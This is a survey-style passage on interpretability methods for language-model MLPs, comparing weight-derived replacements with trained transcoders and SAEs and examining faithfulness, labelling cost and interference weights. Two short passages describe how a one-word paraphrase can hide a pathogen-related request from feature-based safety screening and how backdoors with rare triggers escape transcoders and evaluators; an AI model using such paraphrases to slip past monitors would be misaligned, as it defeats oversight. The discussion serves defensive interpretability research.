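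For a single Gaussian input distribution, there is a way around the table. The best quadratic for the layer is the sum of the best quadratics for its neurons, and each neuron's quadratic depends only on its own pre-activation $y_i$:

$$f(x) \approx b_2 + \sum_i w_i\,\big(c_{0,i} + c_{1,i}\,y_i + c_{2,i}\,y_i^2\big)$$

where $w_i$ is column $i$ of $W_2$. This adds three numbers per neuron to the original weights, or 9,216 for a GPT-2 Small MLP. But it is hardly easier to read than the MLP, because it still has 3,072 terms that each combine all 768 inputs. The large table lets a researcher look up how any two inputs act together on an output, and the compact version doesn't.

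### Low-rank truncation

As a compromise, a researcher can use the eigendecomposition that Pearce and colleagues applied to bilinear MLPs and keep only the $r$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues for each output. Each eigenvector takes 769 numbers, 768 for the vector and one for its eigenvalue. With $r = 8$, the quadratic terms for all 768 outputs take 4.7 million numbers, about as many as the MLP's weights. The two counts are about equal at $r = 8$ for any width, provided the MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries. At a width of 4,096, keeping eight eigenvectors per output reduces the quadratic terms from 34 billion numbers to 134 million.

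Truncation discards every interaction outside the directions kept. Ranking by eigenvalue can also discard the wrong directions, because each term contributes $\lambda_i\,(q_i \cdot x)^2$, which depends on the input as well as the eigenvalue. Suppose one eigenvector has an eigenvalue of 1 and $(q \cdot x)^2$ averages 1 along it, while another has an eigenvalue of 0.2 and an average of 50. The first contributes 1 on average and the second contributes 10, yet ranking by eigenvalue keeps the first over the second. Using input statistics to rank by average contribution fixes this, but still drops interactions that matter only on rare inputs.

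How much is lost by truncating the quadratic depends on how quickly its eigenvalues shrink, and Belrose and Rigg did not measure this for language models. Truncation won't improve the fit if the full quadratic already fits an MLP poorly, and they point out that their method can do little to interpret such an MLP.

### Labelling

Every method requires someone to work out what the parts mean, and the amount of work depends on how many parts there are. Paulo and colleagues first ran their models on 10 million tokens to collect examples of when each feature was active. Llama 3.1 70B then explained each feature using 40 examples of 32 tokens, and each of the two scoring tests used another 100 examples.

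Labelling features at this rate can take more computation than training. Paulo and colleagues' largest transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B has 131,072 features, and training it on 8 billion tokens takes about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ operations, excluding those for running the original model. Explaining every feature means passing at least 168 million tokens through a 70-billion-parameter model, which takes about $2.3 \times 10^{19}$ operations. If the scoring examples are also 32 tokens long, scoring every explanation takes a further five times that amount. Paulo and colleagues scored only about 500 features per network, and 50 on a third test that requires more computation.

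A formula doesn't avoid this work and could add to it. An untruncated quadratic for one GPT-2 Small MLP has 768 eigenvectors for each of 768 outputs, or 589,824 directions, while a transcoder of the size used above has 24,576 features. Keeping only eight eigenvectors per output leaves 6,144 directions, but a researcher would still need meaningful output directions, which Pearce and colleagues got by training SAEs. A short program avoids this work because it is already readable when it is written.

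Researchers can save a lot of work by labelling only the features they need, which may be a few hundred for one attribution graph. But each new prompt produces a new graph, and Ameisen and colleagues note that even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. A person has to interpret each graph, and faster training does not reduce that work.

### When a cheap build matters

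A replacement describes one set of weights, so further training can make it inaccurate. To follow how a mechanism develops over 100 checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), a researcher would need a replacement for each one. At 210 H100-hours per CLT, training them all from scratch would take 21,000 H100-hours. Recomputing a formula 100 times would take minutes, plus, except for zero-data methods, a short run of each checkpoint to update the input statistics.

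The same reasoning applies to a company with dozens of fine-tuned variants of one model, though the saving is smaller because trained replacements can be updated. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues started from the SAEs for the original versions and fine-tuned them on conversations, which made training faster and allowed direct comparisons between the two sets of features. Recomputed factors or eigenvectors don't necessarily match up across versions, so matching them could use up some of the time saved on building them.

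A method that needs little data also helps when the original training text is unavailable. Lieberum and colleagues could use the same kind of text that Google used to train its earlier Gemma models, but outsiders can't. Outsiders can often use public text instead, as Paulo and colleagues did with web text for Llama and Gemma. Missing training text is a bigger problem for a model fine-tuned on, say, private medical records, because public text may rarely activate what the model learned from them.

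Being able to build a replacement with little compute matters much less for a single popular model. If a public transcoder already exists, a researcher who computes a replacement from the weights instead saves no training. The remaining work is labelling parts, reading graphs and running experiments to check them, and a computed replacement reduces that work only if it has fewer or clearer parts.

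## Do trained replacements compute the way the original does?

A replacement could be worth training if its features correspond to steps in the original model's computation. Training doesn't guarantee that correspondence, because the loss only measures how accurate the outputs are and how few features are active. Olah built a small example in which a transcoder reproduces a network's outputs by a different mechanism.

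### A transcoder that memorises an input

The original network in this example takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. It uses two ReLU neurons for each entry:

$$y_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Most entries of an input are zero, and the rest are random values between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on this data recovers the original neurons almost exactly. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$, appear again and again. When $p$ made up 5 percent of the data, the transcoder developed an extra feature that adds

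$$p \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(\lambda\,p \cdot x - b)$$

to the output. The feature responds to $p$ and writes $p$, as if the original network had memorised that input, but the original has no such unit. The sparsity penalty favours this shortcut because it needs one active feature on $p$ where the correct mechanism needs three. Olah found that the amount of memorisation depended on the product of two settings, the strength of the penalty and how often $p$ appeared.

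A version with three entries, all between 0 and 1, shows the consequences. Let $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, so that the extra feature has an activation of 1 on $(1,1,1)$. The features for single entries now have to stay off on this input, since the output would otherwise be too large. Suppose the first becomes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2 - x_3)$ and the other two change in the same way. (Olah's transcoder made a similar adjustment.)

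| Input | Original's output | Transcoder's output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (0.4, 1, 1) | (0.4, 1, 1) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.4) |
| (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) |

The transcoder is exact on the first two inputs and badly wrong on the last two. If inputs like the last two are rare in the training data, they barely affect the average error.

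The Jacobian can show the difference even at $(1,1,1)$, where the outputs agree. Entry $(i,j)$ of this matrix is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. In the original network, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian at $(1,1,1)$ has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The transcoder's Jacobian is all ones, because raising any input raises all three outputs. The cosine similarity between the two matrices, flattened into vectors, is 0.58.

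Olah therefore added a penalty on the difference between the Jacobians:

$$\|J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Multiplying both matrices by random vectors gives a cheap estimate of it. The penalty removed the memorised feature and left some of the others slightly distorted. Olah doesn't recommend an exact match in real models, because superposition probably blurs their Jacobians. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, activating it should produce one large component in the Jacobian and nine small ones that a replacement could ignore. He presents all this as a preliminary note and has low confidence in the details.

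A per-layer transcoder can't differ much from the original computation, because it has to match the real MLP's output before the next layer begins. Olah compares this to forcing two sorting algorithms to have the same memory contents after every step. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, so the ones in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* could skip intermediate steps.

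### Networks with known units

Korznikov and colleagues built their Sparse Transformer, in which only a few neurons per MLP are active at once, to allow similar checks on natural language. They trained it on short children's stories, and its neurons are fairly easy to interpret. In an automated test, a language model described each neuron and used the description to predict where it would be active. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the Sparse Transformer's neurons and 61 percent of the time for those of an ordinary model with the same loss. Researchers can therefore use the Sparse Transformer's neurons as known units to compare learned features with.

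The transcoder for one of these MLPs had the right number of features and the right sparsity, and it reproduced the MLP's outputs closely. But the average similarity between a neuron's output vector and the closest decoder vector was only 0.709, at which the decoder vector accounts for about half of the squared length of the neuron's vector. The output error can still be low because it depends mostly on neurons that are often or strongly active, whereas the similarity score counts every neuron equally. Accurate outputs therefore left much of the mechanism undetermined.

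The SAE matched the neurons less well than the transcoder did, and the gap remained at other sparsity settings. With four active features instead of eight, for example, the similarity was 0.661 for the transcoder and 0.378 for the SAE.

Shabalin and Piotrowski ran a related test on an ordinary MLP from Gemma 3 4B. They trained other gated MLPs to imitate it, then counted how many of the original's 10,240 neurons had a close match in each copy, meaning a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both the input and output directions. The largest copy, which had the same architecture and number of neurons as the original, explained 97.7 percent of the variance but matched only 73 percent of the neurons. A copy with an eighth as many neurons explained 85 percent of the variance but matched fewer than 1 percent of the original's neurons.

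### Features that copy neurons

No one knows the true units of an ordinary language model, but neurons are at least real parts of it. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore looked for transcoder features that correspond to single neurons. In a gated MLP, a neuron's activation is $a = \sigma(g)\,u$, where $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$. When $g$ is large, $\sigma(g)$ is close to $g$, so the activation is close to $gu$ and rises fastest in the direction

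$$\nabla_x a \approx u\,w_{\text{gate}} + g\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If $g$ and $u$ are about the same size, this is the direction of $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ for positive $u$ and $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$ for negative $u$. So the neuron has one input direction for strong positive activations and another for strong negative ones.

A neuron feature is a transcoder feature whose encoder vector is close to one of these directions and whose decoder vector is close to the same neuron's output vector. The researchers required both cosine similarities to exceed 0.6 in some analyses and 0.7 in others. Two random vectors with as many dimensions as Gemma 3 4B's residual stream typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so chance can't explain such matches.

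The table shows seven of the 13 public transcoders examined. Its middle columns cover a single layer two thirds of the way through the model.

| Model | Share of features (threshold 0.6) | Share of activations (threshold 0.6) | Share of activations, average over second half of layers (threshold 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
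| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 4.5% | 47.1% | 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 11.8% | 57.7% | 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.4% | 64.9% | 34% |

Neuron features are usually a small minority, but on average they are active more than ten times as often as other features. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that neuron features account for over half of all activations in late layers. That conclusion depends on the threshold and the layers chosen. Under the stricter definition in the last column, their share of activations ranged from 14 to 59 percent and exceeded half in seven of the 13 transcoders.

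Neuron features are also common in attribution graphs. They made up at least 40 percent of the feature nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one of the transcoders tested, and were less common in early layers. But a neuron feature isn't an exact copy of its neuron. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature responded to only some of the contexts its neuron did, so it was active about a third as often.

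Transcoder features that copy neurons describe real parts of the MLP, but a researcher could get similar units from the weights without training. The case for training therefore depends mainly on the other features.

### Do the other features match the computation?

Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of transcoders with those of the original MLPs. A transcoder's Jacobian at a given token is a sum over its active features:

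$$J_{\text{TC}}(x) = \sum_{f\ \text{active}} d_f\,e_f^\top$$

where $e_f$ and $d_f$ are the feature's encoder and decoder vectors. This makes it possible to test a subset of the features separately. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the similarity to the MLP's Jacobian was about 0.3 for all features together and also about 0.3 for the neuron features alone. For the remaining features it was only about 0.05, although they account for more than a third of activations in that layer. In late layers, an equal number of the MLP's strongest neurons did better than the whole transcoder, by 0.1 to 0.2.

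The comparison favours neurons because the MLP's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. It also measures only responses to very small changes in the input, so a feature could correctly describe what happens when a whole concept appears or disappears and still have the wrong slope at a given point. Even so, a similarity of 0.05 is low, which is a reason not to use these features to predict the effects of small edits.

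If training discovers real units, it should also find the same ones each time. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn mostly different features. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated this test with pairs of TopK transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder had one with a similar encoder and decoder, again with a similarity threshold of 0.7.

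| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Recurring features that are neuron features |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 (78%) |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 (67%) |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 (48%) |

More than 90 percent of neuron features recurred at each of these sizes. Increasing the number of features about thirtyfold only doubled the number that recurred, so most of the additional ones depended on the seed. Similarly, in SAEs trained on the same MLP's output, 83 percent of neuron features recurred, compared with only 1.2 percent of the others.

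Transcoders with JumpReLU gave a different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least four fifths of the recurring features were not neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski say they can't yet explain these. The result counts against their broader claim that only neuron features are stable, and it matters in practice because the Gemma transcoders in their survey also use JumpReLU.

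The researchers also measured how far features move from their random starting points. In a TopK transcoder with 262,000 features, the encoder vectors of neuron features ended up nearly perpendicular to their initial values. The encoder vectors of the other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their initial values, so much of their direction was left over from the random initialisation. This may be partly because the run used only about 0.5 billion tokens, while Paulo and colleagues trained their transcoders on 8 billion. In a JumpReLU transcoder, most of the active features moved far from their starting points whether or not they matched neurons.

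The evidence for cross-layer transcoders is more preliminary. In two public examples, features that wrote more to later layers tended to match neurons less well (correlations from −0.59 to −0.93, depending on the layer). Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that connections across layers may be unfaithful. But some correlation is expected, because a neuron writes only to the output of its own layer, and a feature that copies it should write mostly there too.

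### Are neurons the right standard?

If a model is in superposition, a feature can be real without matching any neuron. Korznikov and colleagues showed this by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse MLPs with 8,192, which it did with a normalised error of 0.078. Each sparse neuron mapped mainly to about 20 ordinary neurons, and each ordinary neuron drew mainly on about 150 sparse ones. One ordinary neuron combined sparse neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time.

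If the MLPs in large models compress a sparser computation in the same way, the most meaningful features would be spread over many neurons. They would not count as neuron features and might also match the blurred Jacobian poorly. They should still recur across seeds, so the seed test is the fairer of the two. Most features of the wide TopK transcoders do poorly on that test, while those of the JumpReLU transcoders do better.

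Ordinary transcoder features are also related to the neurons. When a feature in one of the TopK transcoders was active, the neuron closest to it was among the 128 strongest in the layer 64 percent of the time, compared with about 1 percent by chance. Some features counted as non-neuron features may therefore be combinations of a few neurons, or be active in only some of the contexts where one neuron is.

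### Replacing an MLP with its strongest neurons

When Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced MLPs in Gemma 3 4B with only their strongest neurons for each token (64, for example), the results were poor until they added a trained correction. The likely reason is that Gemma 3 normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the residual stream. The correction is a linear function of the pruned output $y_{\text{top}}$:

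$$\hat{y} = W\,y_{\text{top}} + b$$

After training on about 164 million tokens, the corrected neurons beat transcoders on KL but not on FVU. The same pattern appeared in other models.

Another version added a linear function of the layer's input, like the extra matrix in a skip transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski say the additional terms close only some of the gap in FVU. However, in their comparison across models, adding this linear term takes the neurons' FVU from above the transcoders' to below it. That would put this version ahead of transcoders on both measures.

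Although only the neurons were trained on KL, the experiment shows that a few dozen neurons per layer carry most of the information the model needs for its predictions, provided a trained matrix adjusts their output. Nobody has interpreted that matrix, which has about 6.6 million entries per layer in Gemma 3 4B. The replacement's basic units come from the original weights, but the matrix is trained, so the replacement is only partly weight-derived.

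### What transcoders find that neurons don't

Transcoders have their clearest advantage in the test on two-word phrases such as "social security", where the Gemma 3 4B transcoder had a matching feature for 75.6 percent of phrases and the neurons had almost no matches. The size of the advantage depends on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, an ordinary TopK transcoder reached only 2.6 percent, against 0.6 percent for neurons, while one trained so that smaller subsets of its features also work on their own reached 21.7 percent. A classifier using eight neurons at once could detect the phrases almost perfectly, so the neurons do contain the information, but a single neuron rarely represents a phrase in a form a person could read.

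Transcoders can also separate meanings that share a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski asked Gemma 3 4B to translate the Russian word for "red" and found three relevant neurons in layer 22. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted". A TopK transcoder had two features whose strongest activations were all on the word "red". A weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors approximated the decoder vector of one of these features with a cosine similarity of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the closest single neuron. In this one example, the feature is clearer than any of its neurons and can still be traced to the weights.

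In attribution graphs with 10 to 100 active units per token, the public Gemma transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, meaning that more of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input. The researchers' own TopK transcoders did not have this advantage.

### Small changes in wording

Ladner and Althoff argue that a faithful replacement of a robust model should have mostly the same active features when a sentence is rephrased without changing its meaning. In one of their examples, the strongest features on the original sentence concern growing a pathogen, but after a synonym replaces one word, the strongest features concern workplace culture. Someone who screens requests for safety by reading features could therefore miss the danger.

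They compared the 20 strongest features before and after rephrasing in nine SAEs and transcoders for five models. They measured overlap as the number of features in both sets divided by the number in either. After a one-word change, the average overlap across layers ranged from 0.37 for the GPT-2 SAE to 0.79 for the GPT-2 transcoder. When a language model rephrased the whole sentence, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54, or roughly 5 to 14 shared features out of 20. Other paraphrases may reduce the overlap further, because the search wasn't exhaustive.

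These changes aren't necessarily the replacement's fault. Ladner and Althoff found that the original model changed its own prediction on 21 percent of the one-word paraphrases, so its internal computation may have changed as well. To separate the two causes, they compared the replacement directly with the component it stands for. They call a transcoder $\delta$-equivalent to an MLP on a set of inputs $\mathcal{H}$ if

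$$\max_i\,\big|\mathrm{MLP}(h)_i - \mathrm{TC}(h)_i\big| \le \delta \quad \text{for every } h \in \mathcal{H}$$

For an SAE, the vector is compared with its reconstruction. The set contains the activations from the paraphrases and every point between them. Formal verification gives a value of $\delta$ that is certain to hold, and a search for bad inputs gives one that is certainly too small. In GPT-2, both values rose in later layers, so cautious verification alone doesn't explain the growing gap.

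A worst-case bound can detect shortcuts that an average error misses. In the three-entry example, the transcoder is exact at $(1,1,1)$, but any set that also contains $(0,1,1)$ requires a $\delta$ of at least 1. The bound still only concerns outputs, however. The absolute value function can be written in two ways:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

The first version has two nonlinear units, while the second has one and a direct connection from input to output. Both give the same output for every $x$, and the same slope wherever a slope exists. Neither $\delta$-equivalence nor a comparison of Jacobians can therefore distinguish them, so determining which one a network uses requires looking at its units.

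Ladner and Althoff also fine-tuned a GPT-2 SAE to reduce its worst-case error. This lowered the verified bound on that error by about 90 percent and the average number of active features by 81 percent, to 13.9. But they could guarantee that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would stay the same under paraphrasing. They think GPT-2's own lack of robustness is a reasonable explanation.

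### Agreement and interventions

Some recent replacement models match the original's predictions far more often than the 50 percent that Ameisen and colleagues reported. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen-3 models extract facts from conversations, update stored memories and answer questions from them. Their replacement models, which used per-layer transcoders, predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 97.3 to 98.7 percent of 150 prompts, depending on the model's size. The average KL divergence was below 0.003.

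It isn't clear how much of this agreement comes from the transcoders. Mao and colleagues build their replacement models with error terms, which add back whatever the transcoders get wrong, and they don't say whether the agreement test included these terms. If it did, even poor transcoders should produce near-perfect agreement. The prompts also limit the possible answers, since one of the three tasks is a choice among four fixed words. Ameisen and colleagues, by contrast, excluded prompts on which the original model was very confident.

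Interventions give stronger evidence because they test specific features. In the 4-billion-parameter model, Mao and colleagues zeroed the ten features most important for extracting a fact. This changed the probability of the model's top token by 0.70 more than zeroing random features from the same layers did. They ran these tests on the replacement model with attention frozen, so the results show which features control the replacement but are only indirect evidence of which ones matter in Qwen.

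Shabalin and Piotrowski came closer to testing the original in their study of arithmetic in Llama 3.1 8B, where a transcoder had captured most of a known mechanism. Earlier work had traced two-number addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found 87 transcoder features that write to the same output directions as those neurons, and subtracted the features' contributions from the MLP's output. Accuracy fell from 94.3 to 30.6 percent, nearly as low as the 23.6 percent they got by switching off the neurons themselves.

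Of the 87 features, 63 closely match one of the 28 neurons. Removing only those 63 features lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent, while removing only the other 24 had no noticeable effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that removing all 87 lowered accuracy 45 points more than removing the 63 alone. This casts doubt on their view that the 24 are artefacts of incomplete training. The two groups may partly duplicate each other, in which case testing either one alone would underestimate its importance.

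Even a successful intervention on the original model doesn't prove that a feature is part of its mechanism. In the three-entry example, the memorised feature contributes $(1,1,1)$ to the output on $(1,1,1)$. Subtracting this contribution from the original network's output leaves zero, so the feature looks essential even though the original has no such unit. The subtraction only shows that the output direction matters. Testing whether the feature describes how the network produces that output also requires changing the input. Lowering the first entry would reveal the error, because the original lowers only the first output and the transcoder lowers all three.

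### Training features to follow neurons

If ordinary training leaves too many features close to random directions, better starting points might help. Shabalin and Piotrowski started each encoder vector at one of a neuron's two input directions, plus a little random noise, then trained the transcoder as usual. The transcoder reached the same loss faster and had fewer features that never activated. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the share of features whose encoder had a similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11 to 92 percent.

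TopK features tend to stay close to where they start, so this alignment isn't independent evidence that neurons are the right units. The looser threshold also makes the alignment look more complete than it is. In a comparable transcoder trained this way, about 69 percent of features still didn't qualify as neuron features when both encoder and decoder similarity had to exceed 0.6.

Two other designs constrain the features during training. In one, each feature belongs to a neuron and can be active only when that neuron is among the strongest in the layer. This raised FVU by just 0.026, which suggests that dividing up individual neurons' contexts can account for most of what a transcoder does. The other adds a penalty that pulls each feature towards a combination of four neurons. It raised FVU by 0.018 and worsened KL, but brought the transcoder's Jacobian closer to the MLP's.

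Neither design clearly improved the explanations. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a language model could tell apart the meanings that each method found within a single neuron. All the methods did about equally well when the model saw examples of the meanings themselves. When it had to recognise a meaning from other closely related neurons, an ordinary transcoder and a standard clustering algorithm did best.

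## Do weights alone show what happens on real inputs?

A network's weights determine its response to every possible input, but the network receives only some of those inputs. The main objection to explaining a network from its weights alone is that a connection can look important in the weights but never affect an output, because no real input uses it. The objection also applies to trained replacements when researchers read circuits from the replacements' weights rather than from their activations on particular texts.

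### A connection that never acts

Suppose a residual stream with only two entries has to carry three features, for French text, Python code and chess notation. Three early features write the directions

$$d_{\text{French}} = (1, 0), \qquad d_{\text{code}} = (0.6, 0.8), \qquad d_{\text{chess}} = (-0.8, 0.6)$$

and three later features for the same topics read along the same directions. Researchers often call the fixed part of a connection, the dot product of its two directions, a virtual weight.

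| | Later French feature | Later code feature | Later chess feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early French feature | 1 | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Early code feature | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Early chess feature | −0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The model needs only the three 1s on the diagonal. Suppose an active early feature has an activation of 1 and a later feature stays off unless its input exceeds 0.7. On French text, the early French feature sends 0.6 to the later code feature, which stays off, as it would without the connection. On Python code, the early French feature is off, so the connection contributes nothing. If French and code never occur together, this connection has no effect, although its weight in the table is more than half that of the useful ones.

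It would act on an unusual input, such as code with French comments, where the later code feature would receive 1.6 instead of 1. The effect would be worse on a French article full of chess notation, because the later French and chess features would each receive $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$ and stay off.

No other choice of directions would remove all the unwanted connections. Without them, the table would have nonzero numbers only on its diagonal, giving it rank 3, but every connection here passes through two numbers, which limits the rank to 2. Superposition therefore affects the weights between features as well as the features themselves, even if a researcher has found exactly the right features.

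Unwanted connections between features do the least damage when the features never occur together. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a small network on two sets of 100 features, with only one set in use on any input. The weights between the two sets varied more than those within a set, and some were very large and negative. A likely reason is that a connection no input uses has little effect on the loss, so training does little to shrink it.

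### Interference weights

Olah and colleagues call these unwanted connections interference weights and consider two definitions. Under the first, interference is the difference between a weight and the value it would have if the network had enough dimensions, so a single weight can be partly useful and partly interference. Under the second, a weight as a whole counts as interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged.

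The researchers demonstrated interference in a network trained to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and recover them. When they trained it twice from different random seeds, the useful weights were clearly positive both times, while the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated. In a harder version, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and a less regular circuit, useful weights and interference overlapped in size, so discarding small weights would not have separated them. The researchers describe these results as preliminary and ask readers to treat them with low confidence.

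*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) later tested a trained filter on the harder network. The filter ranks the virtual weights, and the test keeps only the highest-ranked ones. Keeping the right number brought the loss below that of the full network, which suggests that some of the discarded weights had been increasing the loss.

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features are correlated, a network can arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the signal instead of interfering with it. The same weight can therefore be interference or signal, depending on the data. For example, if French text and Python code usually appeared together, the 0.6 in the table would be useful evidence that one accompanies the other.

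### Measuring interference in a language model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a real but very small transformer. It has one layer, a residual stream of 256 entries, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and no normalisation. They trained its 2.9 million parameters on about 98 million tokens of English text and code.

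They fitted a transcoder with 4,096 features to the MLP and multiplied out the matrices between tokens, positions, transcoder features and output scores. This produced 331 million virtual weights, 21 million of which connect tokens and positions directly to output scores. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original if it includes an error term for whatever the transcoder misses.

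The researchers then measured each weight in two ways. Effectiveness estimates how much the model's predictions would change without the weight, in terms of KL divergence. For a weight $w$ that feeds the score of output token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the weight's source and $p_j$ is the probability the model gives to token $j$. Suppose $s = 1$. A weight of 2 towards a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.32. A weight of 4 towards a token with a probability of 0.0001 has an effectiveness of only 0.0008. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect if other parts of the model make its target very unlikely.

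Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\!\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + s\,w\,\mathbf{1}(j\ \text{is correct})\big]$$

For a positive weight, the first term is negative because removing the weight leaves more probability for other tokens. The second term is how much removing it worsens predictions when $j$ is the correct next token. If $j$ is never correct when the source is active, only the first term remains, and the weight can only make predictions worse.

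Turner and colleagues found such a case in the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to predict "E" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token. When the researchers ranked the weights by effectiveness instead of size, "utions" dropped out and "E" rose to second place. This example doesn't depend on the transcoder, because the connection runs from token to output through the model's own embedding matrices.

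Raw weights were sometimes helpful and sometimes misleading. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights pointed to parts of Chinese characters. But for a feature that responds mostly to word endings in French and other European languages, they pointed to Arabic script.

Reading only the direct weights can also give the wrong explanation of a feature, even when those weights are correct. For a feature for line breaks in code, the largest positive direct inputs came from position in the text, which suggested that position determined when the feature was active. But position also reached the feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancelled. Their sum was never more than about 30 percent of what the feature needed to activate.

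### How many weights matter

Turner and colleagues removed the least effective weights first and measured the loss on new text, where the complete model's loss is 3.38.

| Share of virtual weights kept | Number kept | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 30% | 99 million | 0.01 |
| 15% | 50 million | 0.07 |

Most virtual weights have almost no effect on ordinary predictions. Removing weights by size instead of effectiveness hurt performance far more at every level of removal. The remaining weights are still too many to read, since even 50 million is 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Keeping only 1 percent of the virtual weights, roughly the original number of parameters, made performance much worse.

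A more precise measure probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 percent were helpful on average, although many had very small effects. Keeping 90 percent of the total benefit would take an estimated 2.4 percent of the weights (about 8 million), and keeping 99 percent would take 13.6 percent (45 million). These estimates don't account for what happens when many weights are removed together. Turner and colleagues suspect that progress requires better units than tokens and transcoder features, for example units that group tokens by language or part of speech.

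They expect similar interference between the parts that VPD and related methods find in the weights, because those parts also pass information through the residual stream. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether such decompositions separate useful connections from interference in a network where the interference is known.

### Weighting connections by co-activation

Measuring helpfulness for every weight is too expensive in a large model. Ameisen and colleagues use a cheaper correction, target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA), which multiplies each virtual weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often and how strongly its two features are active together:

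$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\,a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\;V_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of the earlier feature and $a_j$ is that of the later one. In the three-topic example, the early French feature and the later code feature are never active on the same token. The average product of their activations is zero, so TWERA removes the connection between them. The two code features are always active together, and their connection keeps its value of 1.

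One feature in an 18-layer model promotes the names of games. Many of its largest virtual weights connected it to unrelated features. With the TWERA correction, the top connections were easier to understand. In a larger sample from the same model, many pairs of features with extremely large positive weights were never active together in about 150 million tokens.

But TWERA handles suppression badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are never active together, and TWERA sets their connection to zero however important it is. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for familiar names suppress features that lead the model to say it can't answer. Turner and colleagues' effectiveness measure avoids this problem by calculating whether the later feature would have turned on without the connection.

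TWERA can also overcorrect by giving high scores to some very small virtual weights because their features are so often active together. The ranking then reflects the text more than the weights, which makes it sensitive to the choice of dataset, as Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) note in *Circuit Insights*. They instead keep only connections that are much stronger than the rest, but they still run the model to check the words these connections suggest, because many features depend on context. TWERA also covers only direct connections along the residual stream, not those through attention.

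Attribution graphs avoid most of this interference because they include only features that are active on one prompt. Olah and colleagues say that avoiding interference was the main reason for studying these graphs. But a global circuit, which should hold for all prompts, must deal with interference whether its features are trained or computed from the weights. Circuits read from transcoders have a further weakness. Shi and colleagues point out that no one has derived a limit on how far the transcoders' approximation errors can distort the circuits' connections.

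### Behaviour that ordinary text doesn't trigger

The objection starts from the fact that weights fix the response to every input. That fact also favours using weights, because it means they contain responses that ordinary text never triggers. For example, if a model has a backdoor triggered by a rare phrase, a transcoder trained on text without that phrase gets no examples of how the MLP responds to it, so nothing in its training would lead it to learn the response. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) similarly points out that an evaluator who doesn't know the trigger never sees the behaviour in testing.

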